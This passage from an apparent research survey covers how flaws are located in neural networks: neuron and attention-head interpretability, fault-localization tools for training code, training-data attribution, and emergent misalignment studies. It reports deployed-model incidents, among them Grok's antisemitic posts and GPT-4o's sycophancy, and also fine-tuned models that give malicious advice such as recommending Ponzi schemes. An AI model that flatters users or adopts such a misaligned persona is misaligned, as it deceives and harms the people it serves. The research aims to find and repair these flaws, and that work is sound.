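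Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that routes each token to only a few groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero for each token, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

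They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by these connections. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the others. Some were truly polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of the neurons. A language model given only a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

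Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view at Anthropic by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. They tested their ideas by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

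In one of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the model answers a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes hacking with theology, even though it always has the same effect on the output.

Two other papers support part of this case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a behaviour through neurons takes no more units than tracing it through the features of a sparse autoencoder. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, show that some of the overlap researchers have counted as superposition comes simply from words with more than one meaning. A neuron that is active for both a lender and a riverside, for example, may be responding to the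 word "bank".

### What the critics accept and dispute

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), who worked on VPD, thinks superposition is unlikely among neurons because the overlap would create too much noise. Linsefors also notes that VPD found fewer active pieces in the neuron layers than there were neurons, whereas crowding would produce more pieces than neurons. But Linsefors does expect the residual stream to store extra features in nearly perpendicular directions, because the need for compression is much greater there. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the 48 layers contain about 307,000 neurons, which all write to the same vector of 1,600 numbers.

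If this is right, the triangle example describes the residual stream better than the neurons. An engineer might then identify the neurons that write a flawed feature but still need a direction to find that feature in the stream.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of the Goodfire work but asks which inputs it covers, since one purpose of interpretability is to explain behaviour that nobody expected. The same worry applies to the 2.9% figure, which is an average over many predictions. A flaw that appears in one answer out of a thousand could depend on the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed and still have little effect on the average.

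The most detailed reply comes from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues measured one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the removal test on 23 open models. For each, the study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

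| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The study also suggests that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron that only receives tokens of a certain kind will seem selective whatever it does. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim or run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the router depends much less on what the token is.

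### One job per neuron, many neurons per job

The dispute matters less for fault localization than it first seems, because it is mostly about how many functions each neuron has. Someone repairing a flaw needs to know how many neurons each function involves. Even if every neuron had only one function, a single function could still require many neurons.

Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, but that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. For a fact about the Space Needle, they might include one for Washington State and one for towers. The fact is spread across many neurons, as the older view held, but an engineer can tell what those neurons represent.

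The figures from inneratom-ai give a loose upper limit on how many neurons a flaw involves. A Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters needs about 286,000 neurons to predict one token almost as well as it does with all of them. Most of these probably contribute to grammar, style and other things unrelated to a particular mistake, so one flaw should involve far fewer. Nobody in this dispute has measured the number for flaws in general.

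Even a neuron with a single function may be a poor place to intervene. Suppose the model wrongly named John as the author of another book, and the "John" neuron contributed to the error. Switching the neuron off would weaken the wrong answer, but also the right answers about the Gospel and the password tool. The neuron works correctly, but something earlier activated it at the wrong moment, just as something earlier stored the zero that made the tile program crash when it divided.

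Because positive and negative activations are counted separately, a neuron with one function for each sign counts as having two, and zeroing it removes both. To remove only one, an engineer would have to suppress only activations of that sign. The Colorado neuron is a harder case, because if its rare tornado response caused the fault, switching the neuron off would mostly remove its response to Colorado.

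Legible neurons would nevertheless provide something the earlier methods lack, a description of what each neuron does. DeepFault can flag a neuron as suspicious but can't show its function, so nobody can tell a detector of vertical strokes from a defective unit. With a reliable description, an engineer could see that a neuron that responds to stickers should not influence the answer "60 km/h". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap apply this approach to models that acquired a hidden behaviour through further training. They compare each neuron with its counterpart in the base model, and report that neurons help an auditor find the behaviour. As with *Weight Patching*, the comparison requires a version of the model from before the change.

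Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the groups that did most to promote the search for components, has changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including tracing the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which part of the context drove its decision. Either finding can explain a failure without identifying a specific neuron.

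### Capabilities that depend on a few attention heads

Attention heads are much larger units than neurons, and some abilities seem to depend on only a few of them. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics, writing code, swearing and rhyming in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Switching off as few as five heads reduced performance on one of these abilities by up to 60% and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

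To find the heads, one could switch off each in turn, keep the one whose loss hurts most, and start again. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, finding five this way takes 5,120 evaluations. Bair and colleagues instead switch off many random combinations of heads, much as Sun and colleagues masked random pixels. They treat the model's accuracy in each run as a simple sum:

accuracy ≈ normal accuracy + the sum of the effects of the heads switched off

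A regression then estimates each head's effect, with a penalty that sets most effects to zero. This takes up to 50 times fewer evaluations (about 100 evaluations in the example) because only a few heads matter for any one task.

The sum ignores interactions between heads. Self-repair, for example, can make the effect of switching off two heads together larger than their separate effects combined. Bair and colleagues treat such interactions as noise, and justify this by showing that the heads they find cause large losses when switched off together. This confirms that those heads matter, but it can't rule out that the regression missed others.

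The result fits with the scattered facts that Shone and Dunlap describe, since attention heads move information between tokens and many different calculations may pass through the same few heads. It is harder to reconcile with Bushnaq and colleagues' finding that attention computations span several heads. Model size may be part of the reason, since Bair and colleagues found that larger models tend to concentrate abilities in fewer heads, and the model that Bushnaq and colleagues divided up was tiny. A computation that spans several heads could also fit within a group of five.

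In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each head has more than a million weights of its own, so a list of five heads still covers more than five million weights. Some heads also serve many abilities at once, and switching those off damages the model's overall performance.

Finding the heads that support an ability does not necessarily locate a flaw in it, either. Suppose a model can add but regularly fails to carry a digit. Switching off its five most important mathematics heads would not fix the carrying, and the model would get more sums wrong, including those it used to get right. The list of heads would give an engineer somewhere to start looking, but the mistake could easily be outside it. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads for a task and switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly, so an essential part of the calculation takes place elsewhere.

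## Is the fault in the weights or in what produced them?

Engineers who find the attention heads or neurons behind a flaw rarely edit them by hand. They usually change something about the training and train the network again. In *DeepFD*, Cao, Wen and colleagues (2022) argue that the search for the fault should also start with the training. In their view, naming faulty neurons, as DeepFault does, gives developers nothing to act on. Many poor networks come from mistakes in the training program, which is ordinary code where a faulty line can be identified. They also warn that adjusting the weights can hide such a mistake, because the developer may stop looking once the network improves and leave the faulty line in place for the next run.

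### A network that always answers 1

A training program is usually short. It lists the network's layers and their activation functions, and sets the loss (or cost) function, the optimizer, the learning rate, and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. The optimizer is the rule for turning gradients into weight changes, and the learning rate is the step size in that rule. If one of these lines contains a bad choice, the program often still runs to the end but produces a network that works badly. Coverage can't identify the faulty line because every line runs each time.

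Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *DeepDiagnosis*, take an example from Stack Overflow. A developer wanted a network to sort inputs into two classes, but its accuracy was poor. The network had one output neuron, to which the program applied a function called softmax. Softmax turns a layer's outputs into shares that add up to 1:

share of output *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … + e^(*z*ₙ))

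With a single output, softmax is e^(*z*₁) / e^(*z*₁), which is always 1, so the network gives the same answer to every input. The developer should have used the sigmoid function, which turns one number into a value between 0 and 1.

This fault is as clear as the plus sign in the tile program. One line of the network's code doesn't do what the developer wanted, and replacing it lets the network learn. Nobody could have found the fault in the weights, because every possible set of weights gives the same answer.

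### Symptoms during training

Several tools look for such mistakes by monitoring the numbers inside a network while it trains. The first was DeepLocalize (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021). After each batch of examples, it records the loss and every layer's outputs, weights and gradients. It stops when a number becomes infinite or undefined, when a layer's average stays at zero or stops changing, or when the loss no longer falls. It then reports the layer and the stage of training where the trouble appeared.

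DeepLocalize detected a problem in 34 of 40 faulty programs and located the cause in 21. In other cases it named the wrong layer, because an error in one layer quickly affects its neighbours. For example, one developer had set the learning rate to 0.1 instead of 0.001, and the tool reported an error in the second layer. Similarly, the tile program's crash report gave the line number of the division instead of the line that had stored a zero.

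DeepDiagnosis, the later tool, tries to get from the symptom to the cause. It checks for eight symptoms, including these four:

| Symptom | How the tool detects it | Some possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Dead neurons | More than 70% of a layer's ReLU outputs are zero | Learning rate too high or too low, bad starting weights |
| Saturated neurons | More than half of the inputs to a sigmoid or similar function are beyond 5 or −5 | Badly scaled data, bad starting weights, wrong learning rate |
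| Vanishing gradient | The average gradient falls below 0.0000001 | Too many layers, low learning rate, wrong activation function |
| Unchanged weights | A layer's values stay the same over five steps | Very low learning rate, wrong optimizer, wrong loss function |

A wrong learning rate can cause all four symptoms, but each symptom has other possible causes. The tool therefore runs further checks, combined in a decision tree with 24 rules. To check the learning rate, for example, it divides the size of the gradient by the size of the weights and checks whether the result is about 0.001. In the softmax example, it detected a numerical error in layer 7 after 35 seconds and correctly suggested changing the activation function in layer 8. Across 53 faulty programs, it located the fault in 34 and suggested a correct change in 28.

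Cao and colleagues object to fixed limits such as 70% or 0.001, because nobody can try out every combination to find the best ones. Their tool, DeepFD, learns the connection between symptoms and causes from examples:

1. It trains the network and records 20 signals, such as the loss and the number of times the loss rose.
2. It summarises each signal with eight statistics, such as the mean and the variance, which gives 160 numbers.
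3. Three classifiers use these numbers to decide which of five settings are wrong: the loss function, the optimizer, an activation function, the learning rate or the number of epochs.
4. It searches the source code for the lines that make those settings.

To train the classifiers, Cao and colleagues put between one and five faults into copies of 233 working programs, producing 4,460 faulty versions. They could not tell from the code alone whether a change they had made was a fault. Because training is partly random, they trained each version 20 times and counted it as faulty only if its accuracy was significantly worse than the original's.

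In one real example, a small network trained to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was 1 stayed at around 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The learning rate, the loss function and the number of epochs were all unsuitable. DeepFD identified the three lines responsible, along with two lines that set activation functions. Repairing these settings raised the network's accuracy to 100%.

On 52 real programs, DeepFD diagnosed 52% and located the faulty lines in 42%. The best of the earlier tools reached 27% and 23%. These figures are lenient because naming one of a program's faults was enough, and over half of the programs in the collection had more than one type of fault.

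### Many repairs for one training fault

*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepFD and DeepDiagnosis with two other tools, Neuralint and UMLAUT, and with GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. Neuralint checks the program against 23 rules without training the network, and UMLAUT combines such checks with monitoring. GPT-4 received the source code, a description of the task and a general hint that the program might contain bad settings, but no signals from training.

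The test used 22 faulty programs. Thirteen had one planted fault each, and nine came from Stack Overflow with up to five faults. Kim and colleagues first compared each tool's answer with the known fix. They measured recall, the share of the wrong settings that the tool named. They then repeated the comparison after finding other fixes that worked at least as well:

| Tool | Recall, known fix only | Recall, with alternative fixes |
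|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

GPT-4 took about 15 seconds per program, whereas DeepFD, which trains each network 20 times, took almost five minutes. But GPT-4's lists were long, averaging 6.5 suggestions, and only 39% of the settings it named were part of the known fix, or 46% when alternative fixes were counted. On the real faults, its recall was 0.62 against the known fix and 0.79 with the alternatives. Kim and colleagues attribute its success to how repetitive these mistakes are, since they resemble many examples in the code it learned from.

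Kim and colleagues searched for the alternatives for up to 48 hours per fault. The search changed one setting at a time, trained the resulting network ten times, and continued from the best versions. It found an average of 69 alternatives per planted fault and 28 per real one, but none for four of the 22 faults. On average, the alternatives for real faults differed from the known fix in more than six of about 14 settings.

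Part of the rise in recall is automatic, because Kim and colleagues compared each answer with whichever fix matched it best, and one fault had 291 alternatives. Some alternatives probably also combine a real repair with changes that make no difference. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that a training fault is always in one line. If training stops before the network performs well, a developer may be able to fix it by either raising the learning rate or training for more epochs. The fault is then in the combination of the two settings, since neither is wrong alone. The Microsoft program that confused kilobytes with megabytes had the same kind of fault. Even the softmax fault can be repaired in a second way, by keeping softmax and giving the network two outputs.

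Kim and colleagues' results on repair support the same conclusion. They asked GPT models for better settings without telling them what was wrong, and the models significantly improved 28 of 30 faulty programs. Seven of those programs were versions of one that sorts news articles, each with a different wrong setting. GPT-4's repairs brought all seven to an accuracy of 81%, close to the original's 82%, apparently because it recommended good settings for the task regardless of which one was wrong. Random search, with enough time for 20 training runs, improved 17 of the 30. A developer can therefore repair a training program without locating its fault.

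All these tools are designed for networks that perform badly overall. The traffic-sign network that Sohn and colleagues trained was accurate and presumably showed none of the eight symptoms, but it still misread some signs. If it had learned to misread stop signs with stickers on them, its training images would be the more obvious place to look.

### Tracing an answer to training examples

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes the simplest case, a photograph of a cat labeled "chair". A network can memorize this example and call the cat a chair, a mistake it would not have made if the developers had left the photograph out. The error is then in the data, in one label that differs from what somebody intended. Correcting that label and retraining removes the failure.

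The surest way to find such an example would be to remove each one in turn and retrain, which is impossible with millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example *z* and an answer *q*, the score is

influence of *z* on *q* = ∇*C*(*q*) · *H*⁻¹∇*C*(*z*)

Here ∇*C*(*z*) lists the rates ∂*C*/∂*w* for all the weights on the training example, and ∇*C*(*q*) lists them for the answer. The matrix *H* describes how these rates change as the weights change. For a language model, *H* is far too large to invert, so practical methods approximate it, and the simplest leave it out.

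Suppose a network with two weights calls a new photograph of a cat a chair. These made-up numbers show the scores without *H*:

| Training example | ∇*C*(*z*) | Influence on the answer "chair", where ∇*C*(*q*) = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "chair" | (1, −1) | 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3 |
| Chair labelled "chair" | (1, 1) | 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1 |
| Cat labelled "cat" | (−1, 1) | 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3 |

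A positive score means a training step on the example also makes the answer "chair" more likely. The mislabelled cat has the highest score, and the correctly labelled cat has a negative score.

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. It also ignores the fact that the weights depend on random starting values and the random order of the examples, as well as on the data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points this out and proposes defining influence over many training runs. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports that with existing methods the same example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. The same flaw could therefore have different locations in the data for different copies of a model.

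### How well the scores find the source

As with neurons, testing these methods requires a known right answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that real training data don't provide one, so its experiments mix a small set of harmful examples into a large set of harmless ones. Methods can do well on such tests. Panda and colleagues say theirs reliably detects planted examples that change the opinions expressed by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

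In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well attribution methods find the source of a fact when more than one document teaches it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on 50 invented facts, each about a made-up function that always returns the same value. They then asked about the functions and counted how many of the documents that taught a fact each method placed at the top of its ranking. An influence method called TRAK found about 90% of them when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50 differently worded documents. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Most of the other gradient-based methods did badly throughout, while an ordinary keyword search did well because the functions had unusual names.

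Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to how the methods score a document. They average over all its tokens, although only a few state the fact. The usual cost also gives those few tokens very little weight once the model has learned them. If the model already predicts a token with probability *p*,

gradient of the usual cost = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the log-odds cost

where the log-odds cost is −log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). At *p* = 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1% of the alternative. A token that the model has learned perfectly therefore looks as though it taught the model almost nothing. Using the alternative gradient and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens per document raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

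The change of gradient also helped in a test on a separate collection of facts. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy it lost. It lost 8% with TRAK's original scores and 40% with the new gradient. A retraining test is much stronger evidence than a plausible-looking ranking, because influence scores don't always predict the effect of an intervention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

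Yu and colleagues knew every source because they had invented the facts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) examined what models learn from ordinary text. They trained small language models on a large collection of text, then trained others on the same collection without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or supported certain facts. For patterns and facts that only the first models had learned, they checked whether the removed sentences were among the ten with the highest influence.

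The results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten showed the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", only 30% did, although keyword search found them perfectly. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. The test conditions were also favourable, because the scores compared a right answer with a wrong one, and an engineer investigating a real failure may not have such a pair. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so another run might have given somewhat different rankings.

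### Flaws that rest on many examples

Low figures like these could mean that the methods miss the real source. But Sindlinger and colleagues also found signs that the source is often spread across multiple training sentences. In the model they trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the most influential sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects. Similarly, a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" can partly support "The boy hurt himself", although it contains no reflexive.

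Removing the obvious sources had less effect than one might expect. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, and most sentences that mentioned a rarer part alone. Accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Of the roughly 660 facts the original model got right, the new one got 261 wrong and about 400 right. It also got some right that the original had missed, partly because removing a name also removed a likely wrong answer. The search may have missed some sentences, and general patterns may have been enough to produce some of the 400 correct answers, but indirect evidence probably accounts for part of the rest.

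Methods that estimate the effect of removing a single training example have trouble when many examples teach the same thing. If 50 documents state the same falsehood, the model will probably still repeat it after one is removed. Each document has almost no influence alone, although together they are the whole cause. Similarly, when two neurons could each activate a third, ablating either one had no effect. A flaw caused by thousands of loosely related sentences is even harder to trace, because nobody can say exactly which sentences belong to the group.

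Scoring training examples by their influence on a general behaviour instead of one answer may help. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines this influence for any behaviour that researchers can measure as a number. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, the usual scores are higher for examples that share general concepts with the question, while a score based on the concept itself finds the relevant trait more directly. Yu and colleagues also warn against relying on document scores in serious cases, such as copyright disputes or emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour caused by training on narrow bad examples).

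### Three failures in deployed models

Companies rarely publicly explain why a deployed model misbehaved, but three did in 2025, and each traced the problem to something other than individual neurons and weights.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, explains that its Claude models had given worse answers over the previous weeks because of three bugs in the systems that run them. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. The second, a wrong configuration, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third was in the compiler, which translates the code for the chips. It sometimes made the software pick from the wrong tokens instead of the most probable ones.

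This was a software fault, in code and settings that engineers could correct. The same weights would have given normal answers on a correctly configured server, so searching them for faulty neurons would have been futile. The compiler bug still had more than one possible location. Anthropic's engineers had exposed it by removing an older workaround from their own code. They avoided it by choosing a slower but exact way to select tokens, and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix.

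In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts on the social network X, including praise for Hitler. A few days later, xAI said that a code update had added outdated instructions to the text Grok receives before it answers, and that they had been active for 16 hours. To find the instructions responsible, its engineers ran what they called ablations, in this case on lines of English, and identified three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

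Here too there were faulty lines, both in the instructions and in the code that added them. xAI stressed that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, which seems to me only partly right. Removing the lines stopped the posts, which shows that the lines were necessary, but none of them mentions Jews or Hitler. Something in the weights turned a request to be blunt and engaging into antisemitism, and a model with different training might have followed the same lines without doing so. Deleting the lines clearly fixed the code update, but it may only have worked around the model's tendency to respond that way.

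In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew it within days but found no single cause comparable to a faulty line of code. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published in May, explains that the update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of what the model remembered about a user, and an extra reward during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

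The code that added the thumbs-up reward did what its developers intended, but the reward's weight was wrong relative to the other signals, much as a learning rate can be wrong for one number of epochs and right for another. One bad training example would not explain the change either, since the ratings came from a great many users, and a thumbs-up for a kind answer is not a mistake in the way that labelling a cat "chair" is. OpenAI first softened the behaviour by changing the model's instructions and then restored the previous version, which it could do without deciding which of the changes had been at fault.

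## What can it mean to say where a flaw is?

To locate a flaw such as GPT-4o's flattery, an engineer must decide what counts as its location. Researchers have used "location" in at least five senses, which usually identify the same line in a simple program but can identify different places in a neural network.

### Five senses of location

| Sense | A part is the location if | Methods that look for it |
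|---|---|---|
| Correlation | its activity goes with the failure | Tarantula, DeepFault |
| Removal | taking it out stops the failure | Ablation |
| Restoration | putting it back, or copying it into a sound version, brings the failure back | Activation patching, weight patching |
| Smallest repair | the smallest change that corrects the failure is there | Arachne |
| Origin | the programmer or the training introduced the failure there | Influence functions, NeuRecover |

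Suppose the tile shop charges 35 euros per pack, or 30 euros per pack for orders of more than 20 packs:

```
1  if packs > 20:
2      price = packs + 30
3  else:
4      price = packs * 35
5  print(price)
```

Line 2 adds where it should multiply, so 25 packs cost 55 euros instead of 750. The line runs in every failing test and in no passing one, which gives it the highest possible Tarantula and Ochiai scores. Deleting it removes the wrong price, but the program then stops with an error because it has no price to print. Restoring the plus sign in a corrected copy brings the wrong price back. The smallest repair replaces one character in line 2, and the project's history will show that somebody typed the plus sign there.

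Other lines can satisfy some of the senses. For example, deleting line 5 also stops the wrong price from appearing, but line 5 runs in passing tests too and needs no repair. Only line 2 satisfies all five senses, so a programmer who says the bug is in line 2 doesn't have to explain which sense of "in" they mean.

### Two weights, one function

The smallest repair may seem the most practical of the five senses, since it tells an engineer what to change. But it can depend on how a network happens to store a function. The simplest example has two weights, one after the other:

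output = *w*₁ × *w*₂ × *x*

The output should be 2*x*. With weights of 1 and 3, or of 3 and 1, it is 3*x*. These are the changes to a single weight that would correct it:

| *w*₁ and *w*₂ | Output | Change only *w*₁ | Change only *w*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 3*x* | from 1 to 0.67 | from 3 to 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 3*x* | from 3 to 2 | from 1 to 0.67 |

The smallest change is to *w*₁ in the first network and to *w*₂ in the second. Yet the two networks give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test could tell them apart.

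If we measure the changes as percentages, the two weights tie in both networks, because each of the four changes reduces a weight by a third. If both weights may change, the smallest repair of the first network moves *w*₁ to about 0.68 and *w*₂ to about 2.93. Retraining doesn't place the flaw in one weight either. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a training step changes *w*₁ three times as much as *w*₂ in the first network, and the reverse in the second.

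In a program, the names of the numbers would show which one to correct. Suppose the tile shop's software multiplied 1 coat of sealant by 3 litres per coat, but the floor needed 2 litres. A programmer would change the litres per coat to 2 rather than change the number of coats to two thirds.

### A flaw with a known beginning

Emergent misalignment is a good test of the five senses because researchers can produce this flaw on demand and still have the model from before it appeared. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict this result, according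 to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues got them in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48, as Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Other bad data have the same effect. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when they asked for ways to make money quickly.

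The fine-tuning data are the obvious origin, but it is hard to say which part of them. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the origin is in the combination of the code and the request. It is also spread across many examples. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, they saw misalignment once a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was bad.

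The change to the weights can be tiny. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues produced the flaw with a rank-1 adapter. An adapter is a set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. A rank-1 adapter adds a single piece to one weight matrix. That piece responds to one direction in the matrix's input and changes its output along one direction, like the pieces into which Bushnaq and colleagues divided a model.

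For such a model, four of the senses give the same location, the adapter. Training put the flaw there, deleting the adapter removes the flaw, adding it back restores the flaw, and no other repair is as simple or as complete. But the experimenters determined this location when they chose which matrix to adapt and froze everything else. The same flaw appears when adapters change weights throughout the network. A rank-1 adapter is also too small to contain all the information needed to recommend a Ponzi scheme, so it must use something the model learned earlier.

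### The persona behind the answers

Soligo and colleagues looked for that something in the activations. They took the average activations of a misaligned model during its bad answers and subtracted the average during its good ones:

direction = average activation on misaligned answers − average activation on aligned answers

Adding this direction to a normal model's activations, a technique called steering, made the model misaligned. Removing the direction from many differently trained misaligned models made them behave better.

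Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what such directions represent. They ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most. They steered the model with each and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest is active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

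Their explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate such a character, including its other behaviour.

It is less obvious why training doesn't just teach the model to give bad advice on one subject. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, researchers forced a model to learn only bad medical advice by penalising any change in its answers on other subjects. The model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to general questions. However, a generally misaligned model fitted the medical data better, with smaller changes to its weights. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned too. This explains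 why training leads to the general solution, but not why that solution needs smaller changes to the weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested.

### Where the senses agree and where they part

Correlation, removal and restoration all point to directions in the middle layers, and fine-tuning on different subjects produces similar directions. This similarity may not hold for every kind of misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) examines a related flaw and finds a different direction for each subject, with no single "evilness" vector.

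Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. To rank the heads, they copied each one's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the outputs of a model's top five heads with those of the original gave these percentages of misaligned answers:

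| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Removal therefore supports these heads as a location, at least for two of the three models. Restoration supports them less strongly, because copying all five into the original model produced only about a fifth to a half of the full shift in the misaligned direction. All the percentages come from answers to nine questions, scored by a language model, and each percentage in the first two columns is based on only 144 answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that misalignment rates change substantially when different judges score the same answers.

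The senses differ more for individual features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's approach on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They took the features whose activations had risen most and selected 126 whose descriptions suggested a connection with misalignment. Only 25 caused misalignment when used for steering, and a feature's rank by activation did not predict its effect. So a ranking by correlation, such as DeepFault's, would have been a poor guide to what causes the behaviour.

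Restoration and removal also gave different results. In two of the four models, the feature that most strongly caused misalignment could not reliably be used to suppress it. In another, steering with one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning had never produced more than 35%. Evidently, a direction can produce a flaw even if training did not produce the flaw through that direction.

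The effect of removing directions can even depend on when they are removed. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted a small group of directions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by comparing its activations when it was told that the speaker was reckless with those when it was told that the speaker was careful. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Removing the same directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so they were much less necessary once the flaw had formed. Removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, which may mean the model lost the ability to play any bad character.

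Nadaf couldn't use these directions to find which weights to edit. Preventing fine-tuning from changing the weights along them had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7%. Three edits to the weights after training also failed. But Nadaf tested only one model, and none of the three edits targeted the weight directions where fine-tuning had concentrated its changes.

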